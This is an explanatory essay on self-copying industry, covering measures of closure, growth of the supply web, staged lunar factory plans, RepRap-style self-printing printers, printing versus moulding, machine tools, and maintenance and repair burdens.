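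Diffusion also becomes too slow at larger scales, because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. A protein that crosses a bacterium one micrometre wide in a hundredth of a second would need about 300 years to drift one metre through the same fluid. Maerkl calls the lack of a "sea of freely moving parts" a major fundamental problem for an electromechanical version of von Neumann's machine. Factories move parts with conveyors, vehicles and robot arms instead, so a self-copying industry has to make those as well.

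Another objection is that nobody designed cells. They evolved over billions of years through trial and error in vast numbers of organisms, so we cannot infer from a bacterium how long engineers would need to find a comparable design. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen raised the related puzzle that if only a universal constructor can make another, the first could never have arisen. Jun and colleagues answer that a rough constructor can produce slightly better ones through random changes to its instructions. Industry avoids this problem because people and existing factories can build the first copy.

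The doubling times of bacteria do not carry over to factories either. Among single-celled and invertebrate animals and similar organisms, Lynch and colleagues find that maximum growth falls roughly as mass to the power of −0.2, so a species a million times heavier grows about a sixteenth as fast. They suspect this is because larger organisms have smaller populations, in which slightly harmful mutations build up more easily. That would not affect a factory, so the trend is a poor guide to whether factories would double quickly or slowly. The ribosome formula does carry over. A machine's copying time depends on how much work it takes to make one, how fast the machine works, and how much of its time goes into making more machines. For a lathe or a steelworks, those numbers have to come from industrial data.

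The most serious limit on the argument from biology is that no organism makes bulk metal, grid electricity or computer chips. Adamala hopes that biology will one day move "all the atoms we're moving in our economy", and engineered cells may well take over some chemical manufacturing. But an AI population runs on chips and electricity, and a lunar factory needs motors and metal structures. Bacteria achieve closure partly because they need none of these products, nor the mines, furnaces and clean rooms required to make them.

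## How much of the supply web must be included?

A self-copying industry with no outside suppliers has to include every plant in its supply web, however little each one produces. A system that can import some of its parts can choose what to leave out, and the omitted portion can look tiny or enormous depending on the measure.

### Four measures of closure

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) lists the masses of a first set of lunar machines. The set includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It weighs about 7.7 tonnes, including about 390 kilograms of electronics. A system that could make everything in the set except the electronics would have 95% closure by mass. But at least eight of the nine types of machine contain electronics, so the system could finish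 at most one type without imported electronics.

Measuring closure by money makes expensive parts count for more. *The AI industrial explosion* puts the price of a server with eight AI chips at about $275,000, or about $425,000 with the building, cooling, power equipment and networking included. A system that could make everything except the servers would supply only 35% of a data centre by value, although concrete, steel and cooling equipment make up most of the mass. Price is a better guide than mass to the effort behind a part, but it also includes profits, research costs and today's wages, and prices would be very different in an automated economy.

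Chirikjian and colleagues proposed measuring the degree of self-replication, which is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of the parts it starts with. If the parts differ widely in complexity, Chirikjian recommends using the most complex one, since an average could hide a single very complex import. Complexity can be measured, for example, by counting solid pieces, adding up the energy needed to make something, or taking the length of the computer program that would produce it. Chirikjian suggests that the degree might be in the millions for a bacterium, which starts with small molecules, but only in the tens or hundreds for existing robots.

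*Robotic Budding* (2026) describes a robot with a low degree of self-replication. A human operator steers the parent robot so that it docks with spare modules one at a time, then releases them as a second robot of the same design. If the robot's complexity is the sum of its modules' complexities and the modules are alike, its degree of self-replication equals the number of modules. Microchips can similarly keep the degree low in much larger systems. Suppose a factory makes everything from ore except 50 identical chips, and each chip has more features than the rest of the factory. Counted by features, the factory's degree of self-replication is between 50 and 51, even if its closure by mass is above 99%.

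The best measure of closure depends on what limits imports. Mass matters most for a lunar factory, because every kilogram must be launched, while cost matters most for a company that buys its parts on the open market. If there are no suppliers, the system must make every type of part it needs. A system that needs 10,000 types and can make 9,990 has 99.9% closure by type, but it will stop reproducing when it runs out of any of the other ten.

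### How a parts list grows

Freitas and Zachary's condition for closure, that each part must call for less than one new part on average, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a factory starts with a list of *N* types of part, and making each type requires *m* types, on average, that are not yet on the list. The first round of additions contains *Nm* types. Making those requires another *Nm*² types, then *Nm*³, and so on. The complete list is

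*N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …) = *N*/(1 − *m*),

provided that *m* is below one. At *m* = 0.8, a list of 1,000 types grows by 800, then 640, then 512, and ends at 5,000. At *m* = 0.99 it ends at 100,000. At one or above, the rounds never shrink, so the list never ends.

When *m* is close to one, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the estimated length of the final list. The list is half as long at *m* = 0.98 as at *m* = 0.99. A design can also look well advanced when most of its parts are still missing. After nine rounds of additions, a designer has found 89% of the final list at *m* = 0.8 but less than 10% at *m* = 0.99.

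If designers use only existing technology, the list ends at the latest when it includes everything the world's industries use. Whether it ends much earlier depends on how quickly *m* falls as the list gets longer, but Freitas and Zachary give no measured value of *m* for a real factory.

Imports can also stop the list from growing indefinitely, because the factory doesn't need machines to make the parts it imports. Suppose *m* is 1.1 and the designer imports a fifth of the new types. Each part made locally then adds only 0.88 new types for the factory to make. Starting from 1,000 types, the list ends with about 8,300 made locally and 1,800 imported. Some parts require far more new equipment than others, so importing those would shorten the list further.

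### What the imports cost

Imports are a problem because a growing system needs more and more of them. At 96% closure by mass, a 100-tonne seed needs about 4,100 tonnes of imports to double ten times. Cumulative imports exceed the seed's mass during the fifth doubling.

For a lunar factory, Metzger and colleagues assume that launching to low Earth orbit costs $10,000 per kilogram and that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires putting four kilograms in orbit. At those rates, launching the seed costs $4 billion and the imports about $160 billion. Cheaper rockets would reduce both costs, but the imports would still weigh about 41 times as much as the seed. Raising closure to 99% cuts the imports to about 1,000 tonnes, and 99.9% cuts them to about 100 tonnes, roughly the mass of the seed.

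The supplier's capacity also limits growth. At 96% closure, each imported tonne supports 25 tonnes of new equipment. If the supplier can send only 100 tonnes a year, the system can add no more than 2,500 tonnes a year, however large it gets. A 2,500-tonne system could double in a year, but a 25,000-tonne system would need ten years.

In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) accepts partial closure in return for a simpler design. The factory would make almost all of its own parts but get its most complicated machinery from Earth. Astronauts or remote operators would run it, and their number would have to grow with the factory. Shubov thinks a fully autonomous version might come only after people have colonised the solar system.

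Designers can sometimes avoid an import by accepting worse performance. Shubov cites estimates that a 10-megawatt nuclear power station in space would weigh 11 kilograms per kilowatt with a potassium-vapour turbine and 21 with a Stirling engine, a piston engine driven by external heat. Stirling engines are much easier to make, whereas the turbines would have to come from Earth. A power station with Stirling engines would be almost twice as heavy, but nearly all of it could be made from local metal.

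Partial closure cannot sustain unlimited growth. Shubov imagines about 50 doublings, ending with 10 billion billion tonnes of structures and machinery around the Sun. If only 0.1% of that came from Earth, the imports would equal roughly five million years of world steel production at today's rate. Shubov therefore expects space colonies to make almost all of their machinery by then.

Chirikjian sees an advantage in incomplete closure, because a system that relies on outside supplies cannot keep replicating out of control. People could stop a self-copying industry from growing by withholding a single vitamin part, if the industry had no stockpile of it and could neither make it nor design around it.

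### A staged plan for the Moon

Metzger and colleagues propose to reach full closure gradually. The first machines to land would be advanced but too few to copy themselves. They would build a cruder second generation from lunar materials, and later generations would recover the lost quality. The second generation would weigh 2.5 times as much as the first for the same capacity, because poor alloys require thicker parts. Operators on Earth would control the early machines, and later ones would be increasingly autonomous.

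| Generation | Materials and products made | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside complete machines |
| 2 | The same, then plastics, rubber and some chemicals | Mostly imported, with a few crude local components |
| 3 | More chemicals and simple fabrics | 90% local, but chips imported |
| 4 | Advanced materials, large equipment such as lithography machines | 95% local |
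| 5 | Large-scale production, including basic chips | 99% local |
| 6 | All necessary materials | 100% local |

The percentages are targets. The cheaper version of the plan lands 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years and ends with an industry of 156 tonnes and 60 humanoid robots. The faster version lands 41 tonnes and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes and up to 100,000 robots.

In the faster version, electronics soon become too heavy to import. If they stayed at 5% of the total mass, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would contain about 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly 50 times the total mass that the plan lands. Importing only the chips would work for longer. If a chip-making machine weighs 35,000 times as much as the chips in the seed, the ratio Freitas and Merkle give for a small system, chip imports would take about 15 doublings to match the machine's weight. A real chip plant contains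 many machines, so matching its weight would take even longer. But chip imports keep doubling with the industry, and Metzger and colleagues calculate that even chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. The industry could therefore start with imported chips but would eventually have to make its own on the Moon.

Under the plan, only the network as a whole would need full closure, so individual sites would not have to copy themselves. A single laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, just as a few plants supply much of the Earth. It could be larger and more efficient than a laboratory that served a single factory.

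The weakest part of the plan is making chips on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues allow for 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal reinforcement for dust-free laboratories, but they do not design the lithography machines or list their parts. They expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build these machines there as easily as people do on Earth. They call their assessment very rough, and their launch figures exclude the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators.

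### Which industries could disappear?

Another way to estimate the size of the supply web is to start with the whole economy and remove whatever self-reproduction does not need. In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder uses US input-output tables to find the mix of industries that would let a fully automated economy grow fastest if it reinvested all its output. Consumer goods disappear from this mix because factories don't use them as materials or equipment, and heavy industry makes up a larger share.

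| Sector | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six sectors account for about 10% of output today and 62% in the fastest-growing mix. Robot manufacturing and data centres, which replace the workers, add only about 2%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts mining at only about 1% of output and says it makes no difference to this economy whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Most of America's roughly $50 trillion in buildings and equipment is in sectors such as housing, shops, commercial property and healthcare, which are much larger than self-reproduction requires (*The AI industrial explosion*).

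Factories also buy things that only their workers need. If a mine pays for its workers' lunches, the tables count the lunches as an input to ore. A later part of *The AI industrial explosion* goes through the tables row by row to remove such costs. Binder removes offices, shops, hotels and payroll systems completely, and the largest savings come from office space. Binder keeps warehouses, factory buildings and vehicles, but takes 10% off their cost for toilets, car parks, drivers' cabs and the like. The paper removes only part of the cost of legal, accounting and management services, because an automated company would still need audits and have to decide where to invest.

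These cuts remove a large share of spending, but probably a much smaller share of part types. An industry disappears only if no factory uses any of its products, and few industries are that isolated. Textile mills make filter cloth and conveyor belts as well as clothes. A glassworks might still have to make the glass fibre in circuit boards even if it stopped making wine bottles. Without consumers, both industries would shrink but keep much of their equipment and most of their suppliers.

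Input-output tables are a good guide to large flows of material. In 1945 their inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that he was off by no more than a couple of percentage points. The tables are much less useful for finding missing parts, because a reagent that costs very little can be essential to a whole industry and yet share a row with hundreds of other chemicals. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that American industry could make the machines it now imports at about the same cost as similar domestic ones. The resulting mix gives the proportions of a self-copying industry, but not the number of different products it would have to make.

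### The last few per cent

A similar problem arises with chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a lunar factory could achieve more than 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Reaching 100% would take between 45 and nearly 3,000 kilograms, depending on which elements the design used. They concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%.

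Chirikjian adds lasers and some chemical reagents to the usual vitamin parts, such as chips and bearings. Catalysts, seals and lubricants also belong on the list, though they are easy to overlook. A factory needs only small amounts of these things, but making them takes specialised equipment that would stand idle most of the time in a small system. A bearing works needs very clean steel, furnaces to harden it and precision grinding machines. Nitric acid plants use a fine gauze of platinum and rhodium as a catalyst, so a few kilograms of metal can require their own mine and refinery.

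Using reagents can add to a factory's imports. Freitas and Zachary's lunar factory uses hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil, and it must replace any acid it fails to recover. The acid also dissolves glass and corrodes many metals, so the tanks, pipes and seals need resistant materials such as fluorine-based plastics, which require their own chemical plant. Ordinary seals and lubricants usually contain carbon, which is scarce in most lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues plan to make rubber and plastics from carbon compounds in the ice at the Moon's poles.

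Chips are the hardest case because they combine all these difficulties. A chip plant needs extremely pure silicon, special gases, light-sensitive coatings, precision optics and air with almost no dust. Few other industries need materials and equipment of this quality, so chips add many new types of items to the parts list just when it should stop growing. Chip-making machines also contain chips, and Metzger and colleagues would build the first lunar lithography machines with chips from Earth. Production is also slow. *The AI industrial explosion* allows 90 days to process a wafer of advanced chips, compared with three days for iron and steel. Accepting worse chips would make the problem easier. Metzger and colleagues expect that the first lunar chips would have fewer transistors than those from Earth but would be good enough to run lunar machinery. This compromise would be harder on an AI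 population, which itself runs on chips, because cruder chips need more silicon and electricity to do the same computation.

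## Can general-purpose fabricators replace specialised plants?

A general-purpose fabricator is a single machine, such as a 3D printer or a machine tool, that makes many different parts from digital instructions. If it can make a part from materials already on the parts list, that part does not require another machine. Suppose this is true of half the parts, so the average number of new types each part requires falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A list that starts with 1,000 types then grows to about 1,800 instead of 10,000. The fabricator's own parts and materials must be on the list too, so the ideal machine would also make itself. The best-known attempt to build such a machine is RepRap.

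### The printer that prints printers

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project and said in *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (2006) that the finished machine would be an example of von Neumann's universal constructor. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), which Bowyer co-wrote, explains the reasoning behind the design. Most designers of self-copying machines try to make them work without outside help, but nearly all living species depend on other species. Clover, for instance, needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. Machines are accurate and don't tire, but they are bad at some manual jobs that a small child can do. The printer would therefore make a kit of parts for people to assemble, and in return it could print other things for them.

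Bowyer's team also chose to build parts in layers by melting a plastic filament and squeezing it through a nozzle, because a small machine might be able to make the equipment for this process. Metal-cutting machines need massive cast bases to withstand large forces. Some other 3D printers use lasers or inkjet heads, which a printer was unlikely to be able to make.

The first production model, Darwin, had a frame of threaded steel rods held together by plastic parts. The team built the first Darwin in May 2007, using plastic parts made on a commercial 3D printer. That machine then printed all but one of the plastic parts for a second. On 29 May 2008, the second machine printed the remaining part, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes.

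Jones and colleagues report that Darwin makes 48% of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners are 73% of all parts, and counting them cuts the printed share to 13%. The printed parts have a volume of 1,200 millilitres and would weigh about 1.5 kilograms in solid plastic. The whole machine weighs 14 kilograms, so the printed share by mass is probably about a tenth. Printing the parts takes about 63 hours at Darwin's usual rate.

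The builder has to buy the motors, electronics, belts, rods and hot end (the heated nozzle assembly that melts the filament). A printed nozzle would melt along with the plastic passing through it, explains Garth Minette, who designed a later RepRap, in *Making a Self-Replicating 3D Printer*, an article from the engineering society ASME. Darwin's nozzle is brass, and its heater is a coil of nichrome wire. In *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, Sells (2009) thought that RepRap might eventually make 94% of itself, but that it probably couldn't make motors, cable, heating elements and some electronics until the far future.

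The printer also needs filament. Bowyer's team suggested that someone with a small starch crop could make their own polylactic acid, a common printing plastic. Most of the steps are easy, but one requires drying lactic acid until it contains less than one part of water in 10 million. The team did this by heating the acid for half an hour while passing dry nitrogen over it. A home producer would therefore need a supply of very dry gas, which the printer cannot make.

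The number of RepRap machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 2,500 by October 2009, doubling roughly every two months. This growth relied on a world economy that already made cheap motors and electronics. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 2,500 were copies made by other RepRaps, and two companies were already selling related printers with laser-cut parts.

### How much of Snappy is Snappy?

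Minette, a web developer, designed a RepRap called Snappy that prints far more of itself. It snaps together from small plastic pieces, and printed racks and gears replace the belts. Hackaday's *The Most Self Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015) gave the printed share as 73%, which is usually taken to mean 73% by volume. Adding useless plastic until the printer contained ten times as much would raise the figure to 96%, as one reader pointed out, but it would not make the printer any more self-sufficient.

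RepRap's *Snappy 3*, a page about the last version, counts parts instead and gives 79%. The builder still has to buy:

- a power supply, controller electronics and wiring
- five motors, four switches and two fans
- the hot end and the gear that feeds it
- a bearing, six screws and six nuts
- a glass plate to print on.

The whole Snappy printer costs about $216. The plastic accounts for about $40 of that, so more than four-fifths of the cost is for other components. Printing the plastic parts of an earlier version took around 150 hours, and Minette told ASME that he could assemble a printer in two and a half hours.

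Printing more of the machine can also make it less accurate. Minette says each generation of Snappy parts is probably slightly worse than the last. Jones and colleagues say RepRaps do not degenerate this way, because the builder can adjust a new machine until it is as accurate as its parent. Both may be right about their own machines. Every one of Jones's Darwins gets new steel rods from a factory, but a Snappy runs on plastic rails that another Snappy may have printed. Minette thinks smooth metal rails would remove several of the inaccuracies.

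Unlike Snappy, most printers moved towards printing fewer of their own parts. Even the second RepRap, Mendel, prints slightly less of itself than Darwin, at 46% excluding fasteners, although it weighs half as much and can print larger objects. Hackaday says the community dropped self-replication around 2011 to pursue profits. The blog xyzdims gives a more practical reason, that printing parts is much slower than moulding plastic or bending sheet metal. Buyers mainly want a cheap, accurate printer, and few care whether it could print its own frame.

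Prusa Research, a Czech manufacturer, is a partial exception. According to Molex's *Prusa Research 3D Printer Build Quality*, it received more than 300,000 orders in 2024 and still makes plastic parts on a large farm of 3D printers. But it uses other methods for large parts. The review *Prusa Core One* describes a recent model with a laser-cut steel frame and printed parts inside.

### The same part, moulded and printed

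Injection moulding forces molten plastic into a steel mould, which shapes the whole part at once. *Fused Filament Fabrication and Injection Moulding of Plastic Packaging* (Bezzina and Refalo, 2023) compares moulding with 3D printing for a make-up compact with a hinged lid. A company in Malta moulds 1.5 million of them a year, and the researchers calculated what it would take to print them from the same plastic.

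| | Moulding | Printing |
|---|---|---|
| Time per compact | 7 seconds | 5 hours |
| Electricity per compact | 18 Wh | 360 Wh |
| Plastic per compact | 29.9 g | 22.4 g |
| Cost per compact | €0.09 | €1.58 |
| Machines needed | 2 | 2,170 |

Printing takes about 2,600 times as long as moulding, uses 20 times as much electricity and costs about 17 times as much. The moulded compacts were also of better quality overall. *Strategic cost and sustainability analyses of injection molding and material extrusion* also found that printing uses more energy, at 5.3 to 16.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram compared with 0.9 to 1.3 for moulding.

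However, some of these differences matter less to a self-copying industry than to a cosmetics company. Filament is the largest part of the printing cost, at €30 a kilogram, while granules of the same plastic cost €1.85. Turning granules into filament takes only about half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, so an industry that made its own filament could avoid much of the extra cost. Making the plastic also takes more energy than shaping it, and printing needs less plastic, so printing uses only about 20% more energy than moulding when Bezzina and Refalo's figures for both stages are added. This comparison somewhat understates printing's disadvantage, because it treats a unit of electricity as equal to a unit of fuel.

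A printer weighs 7 kilograms, while the two moulding machines and their moulds weigh 31 tonnes. At full use, moulding would produce about 144,000 compacts a year for each tonne of equipment, and printing about 99,000. For an industry that had to build its own equipment, printing would therefore be much less wasteful than it appears from the time each part takes. But the printers would contain a much larger number of complicated parts. With five motors each, as in Snappy, 2,170 printers would need nearly 11,000 motors, along with 2,170 controllers and 2,170 hot ends.

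The choice between printing and moulding depends mostly on how many identical parts are needed. Bezzina and Refalo calculate that printing is cheaper below about 20,000 compacts a year, because a mould is expensive however few parts it makes. The break-even point varies with the part and the price of its mould. *Strategic cost and sustainability analyses* puts it at around 70,000 units, while research by Yun Ji, Minsung Kim and Brian Jun Lee, covered in 3D Printing Industry's *Additive manufacturing benchmarked against injection molding in mass customization study*, puts it at 10,263.

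Ji, Kim and Lee also give an example that strongly favours printing. If a factory needs 200 each of 50 different parts, moulding them would take 50 moulds, at a total cost of about $4 million. Printing the same 10,000 parts would cost about $80,000 at the study's lowest price of $7.96 each. Printing also has a shorter lead time. Formlabs' *Race to 1,000 Parts*, a test by a printer manufacturer, puts the lead time at six weeks for moulding and the same day for printing.

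A small seed would resemble this example, because it needs many types of part but only a few of each. It could start with fabricators and add specialised machines for screws, bearings or wire as its output grew. Copying the seed many times would eventually make moulds worthwhile even for parts that each copy uses only once.

### Printing the parts RepRap has to buy

Researchers have recently printed some of the components missing from RepRap's list. Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026), in *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion*, demonstrated what they call the first fully 3D-printed electric motor. They modified a commercial printer to handle five kinds of material, including conductive ink and magnetic pellets, then printed coils, magnets and springs and assembled them. According to MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces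 complex electric machines*, this took about three hours, and the materials cost about 50 cents. Apart from assembly, the only step after printing was magnetising the magnets.

The motor is still far too weak to replace the ones in a printer. It moves back and forth instead of turning, and travels at most 0.318 millimetres, at 41.6 cycles a second. Its magnets produce a field of up to 71 millitesla, whereas neodymium magnets like those in a car motor can reach several hundred at their surface. A fully printed rotary motor is one of the team's next goals, according to MIT News, and Elaskri and Ellery had already been working on one in *3D Printed Motor* (2020). Even a good printed motor would need conductive ink and magnetic pellets, so the parts list would have to include the plants that make them.

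Other groups have printed sensors and grippers as part of a larger piece. Atalla, Derla and colleagues (2026), in *Toward 3D Printable Non-Planar Electroadhesive Structures for Active Anchoring*, printed pads with built-in electrodes that grip by static electricity. At 3,000 volts, the flat pads held with a force of 0.11 to 0.13 newtons, about the weight of a dozen paper clips. *A Monolithic Force-Proprioception Soft Acutuator Enabled by Single-Material 3D printing* (2026) describes a soft, air-driven actuator printed in one piece with its force sensor from a single conductive plastic. Someone still has to remove the supports and connect the wires, but combining parts this way reduces assembly work, which is useful if robots have to do it.

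Printed mechanical parts are closer to practical use. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) tested a humanoid robot joint with 3D-printed gears and an ordinary motor. The joint swung a half-kilogram weight for 60 hours, or about 108,000 cycles. Its efficiency ended near its starting level, but wear in the printed parts gradually increased the slack between the gears, known as backlash. The backlash stayed within acceptable limits, though 60 hours is only two and a half days of continuous work.

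RepRap printers still cannot make the most difficult electronic parts. The RepRap project has printed electric circuitry in experiments and plans to add this ability to future machines, but the chips would still be bought. It hopes to try printing transistors later. A printer that made its own frame, motors and wiring would therefore still depend on a chip plant.

### Lathes that make lathes

Machine tools are a much older kind of general-purpose fabricator. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool to make round parts, such as shafts and screws. A milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the metal to make flat faces, slots and gears. Together they can shape most of the metal parts of another lathe and milling machine. Jones and colleagues credit von Neumann with observing that a well-equipped machine shop can reproduce itself in this sense.

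Machine tools also show that copies need not be less accurate than the originals. Early machinists had only crude tools, yet their successors can work to within a few micrometres. One way to gain accuracy is the three-plate method, which the British engineer Joseph Whitworth publicised in 1840. A machinist coats a roughly flat iron plate with dye and rubs it against another. The dye marks the high spots, which the machinist scrapes down until the two plates fit together.

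Two plates are not enough, because a slightly domed plate can fit perfectly into a slightly hollow one. The machinist therefore uses three and works on each pair in turn. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights by which the plates bulge in the middle, with a negative number for a hollow. For every pair to fit,

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0.

The first two equations make *a* equal to *c*, and the third then makes all three variables zero. Turning the plates against each other exposes twisted surfaces that would otherwise fit together. The machinist ends up with three flat plates without needing a flat one to copy.

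These plates can then serve as a standard for straightening the slides of a lathe, which lets the lathe make more accurate parts. A machine shop can avoid the generational loss that Minette describes by checking new parts against a standard instead of relying on the accuracy of the machine that made them. An automated shop could use the same method, but it would need instruments to find the high spots and a robot or grinding machine to remove them.

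Machine tools still depend on a long supply chain. Their beds are usually heavy iron castings, which resist bending and absorb vibration, so the shop needs a foundry and a supply of iron. Jones and colleagues suggest that concrete could partly replace these castings. Spindles and screws need strong, uniform steel, which has to come from a steelworks.

Cutting tools have to be harder than the metal they cut. Many are made of high-speed steel, which contains metals such as tungsten or molybdenum. Others are made by mixing tungsten carbide powder with cobalt, pressing it into shape and heating it to around 1,400 °C. The edges often last for less than an hour of cutting, so a machine shop needs a constant supply of new or resharpened tools. The shop can use a lathe to make the spindle for another lathe, but it would need other equipment to produce the tungsten for its cutting tools.

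### Where specialised plants are still necessary

Industry uses specialised processes for precision as well as speed. The first two RepRaps position the nozzle to within 0.1 millimetres, which is far too coarse for the balls in a bearing. Grinding and polishing machines can make the balls accurately enough because they do one job under tightly controlled conditions. A general-purpose machine tool can be far more precise than a RepRap, but it would make the balls one at a time, which would be very slow.

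Processing a material can also give it properties that shaping alone cannot. A machine shop can cut electrical steel into motor cores, but cores carved from a block of ordinary steel won't have the same magnetic properties. Printed plastic has a similar limitation, since it tends to be weakest between layers.

Chemistry is the most fundamental obstacle. Printers and machine tools change a material's shape, but they do not turn copper ore into copper or oil into plastic. A fabricator could make many of the parts for a smelter or chemical reactor, but the result would be another specialised plant. The ribosome has the same limitation, since it depends on amino acids that other enzymes make or the cell imports.

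Bulk materials also suit specialised plants because industry uses large amounts of each material in only a few varieties. A steelworks can supply the same few grades of steel for thousands of different parts, so its lack of flexibility matters little. A printer cannot replace such a plant, though this leaves open how small the plant could be.

Fabricators are most useful for making varied parts in small numbers, including parts for the specialised machines. In Bezzina and Refalo's comparison, milling machines cut the steel moulds for the compacts. A pair of moulds produces 3 million compacts over its two-year life, so slow milling hardly matters. A self-copying industry could use a small set of flexible machines to make its moulds, dies and machine parts, but it would still need dedicated plants for its metals, plastics and chemicals.

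## How much work goes into maintenance and repair?

Every machine in a self-copying industry wears out, including the fabricators and the moulds they cut. Freitas and Gilbreath expected any lunar factory to eventually fall into disrepair or become obsolete. They saw replication partly as a way to avoid sending people to overhaul it, since the factory could build its own successor. That works only if the factory lasts long enough to finish the successor. If factories take six years to build a copy but last five years on average, some may last long enough to reproduce, but the population will still die out.

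The net growth rate, *g*, is

*g* = *p* − *d*,

where *p* is the new equipment an industry makes each year as a share of what it already has, and *d* is depreciation, the share it loses each year. An industry with a *p* of 100% and a *d* of 20% grows at 80% a year, so it doubles in about ten months instead of eight. The same wear does far more harm to a slow industry. If *p* is 25%, net growth is only 5%, and doubling takes 14 years instead of less than three. For the six-year factories, *p* is 17% and *d* is 20%, so their number shrinks by about 3% a year.

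### When robots repair robots

Repairs also take labour. Suppose each hour of robot work creates *r* hours of repair work, which other robots do. The fleet then spends a fraction *r* of its time on repairs and has 1 − *r* left for everything else. Because the robots doing repairs also wear out, each useful hour takes a total of 1/(1 − *r*) hours of robot work, which is 1.11 hours at *r* = 0.1 and two hours at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1, repairs take all of the fleet's time, and above that the fleet cannot keep itself running.

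*r* is the average repair time divided by the average working time between failures. If a repair takes ten hours, *r* is 0.01 for a robot that breaks down every 1,000 hours and 0.1 for one that breaks down every 100 hours. Robots can therefore be quite unreliable before repairs take up most of their time, although they also have to maintain the rest of the industry.

Few published tests of humanoid robots last long enough to give a failure rate. *Habilis-β* (2026) measures reliability by how long a robot works without human help, but its test runs typically last an hour. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that opens doors reliably, but its developers did not repeatedly test it walking through them because this could have damaged the robot beyond repair. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that humanoids overheated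 and were damaged while researchers collected data on fast movements, and it lists maintenance among the open questions for longer use.

*Introducing M* (2026) reports one motor failure in ten one-week trials of a social robot in people's homes, or about 1,700 hours including idle time, but a single failure is too few for a good estimate. In *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026), hardware caused 11 of a game-playing robot's 20 recorded failures, and small hardware errors became more common after about five and a half hours of continuous running. Industrial robot arms are much more reliable, typically working for years between major repairs if technicians change their grease, batteries and cables on schedule. But those arms are bolted to the floor, while a humanoid's joints, cables and seals also have to withstand bumps and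 falls.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a design study of an uncrewed one-megawatt data centre in orbit, gives a rough value for *r*. It assumes that robots would do 560 to 700 hours of maintenance a year, including an average of 1.2 unplanned repairs to the robots themselves at 8 to 20 hours each. That puts *r* at about 2 to 3.5%. Planned replacement of robot parts would raise it to 8% at most. These figures are based on assumed, not measured, failure rates.

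### A finished system still needs imports

Vitamin parts also wear out, so an industry that depends on them needs imports even after it stops growing. Suppose they make up 4% of a system's mass and last ten years on average. A system of 25,000 tonnes then contains 1,000 tonnes of them and has to replace 100 tonnes a year to stay the same size. If its supplier can send only 100 tonnes a year, the system cannot grow beyond 25,000 tonnes. If the parts last five years, the limit is 12,500 tonnes.

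The International Space Station needs extensive maintenance even though it makes almost none of its own parts. It has more than 6,000 replaceable units, according to *Managing NASA's International Space Station Logistics and Maintenance Program*. *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) reports that NASA spent about $1 billion a year operating and maintaining the Station's systems between 2019 and 2023. In June 2024 the urine recycling system needed a new pump and there was no spare on board, so the crew had to store urine until a replacement arrived later that month. NASA also expects some parts to become harder to buy as suppliers wind down production before the Station's planned retirement.

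In the same audit, about 588 of 619 parts in orbit were working beyond their planned lifetimes, and more than 95% were failing no more often than engineers had predicted. But McTigue, Parisi and colleagues (2023) explain that crews can also send large units back to Earth for repair, and that flight controllers guide them through complicated jobs in real time, which in the terms used for closure means that the Station imports information as well as matter.

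### Maintenance in today's economy

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts 6.1 million of the country's 155.5 million employees, or 3.9%, in installation, maintenance and repair. Only about 440,000 of them are industrial machinery mechanics. The total includes more than 700,000 car mechanics, as well as people who install new equipment. But it leaves out machine operators who clean and adjust their own machines, and most electricians and plumbers, whom the bureau counts as construction workers. Maintenance would probably take a larger share of the work in a self-copying industry, because heavy industry would make up more of its output.

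Automating production does not necessarily eliminate maintenance and repair jobs. Even "lights-out" factories, where machines run for long periods with nobody on the production floor, rely on technicians to service the machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects maintenance and repair jobs to grow faster than average between 2024 and 2034. Human workers also need upkeep, including healthcare. The United States has 9.8 million healthcare practitioners and technicians, more than its installers and repairers combined, although many of the patients they treat are not workers.

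Depreciation is higher than one would expect from these employment figures, at roughly a sixth of gross domestic product in the US national accounts. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* gives typical rates of 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for buildings and other structures. Much of this depreciation is obsolescence, which lowers a machine's value but does not stop it working. Similarly, in Turyshev's design, planned upgrades and replacements account for about half of the 5.3 to 9 tonnes of supplies that the data centre needs each year, while random failures account for less than a quarter.

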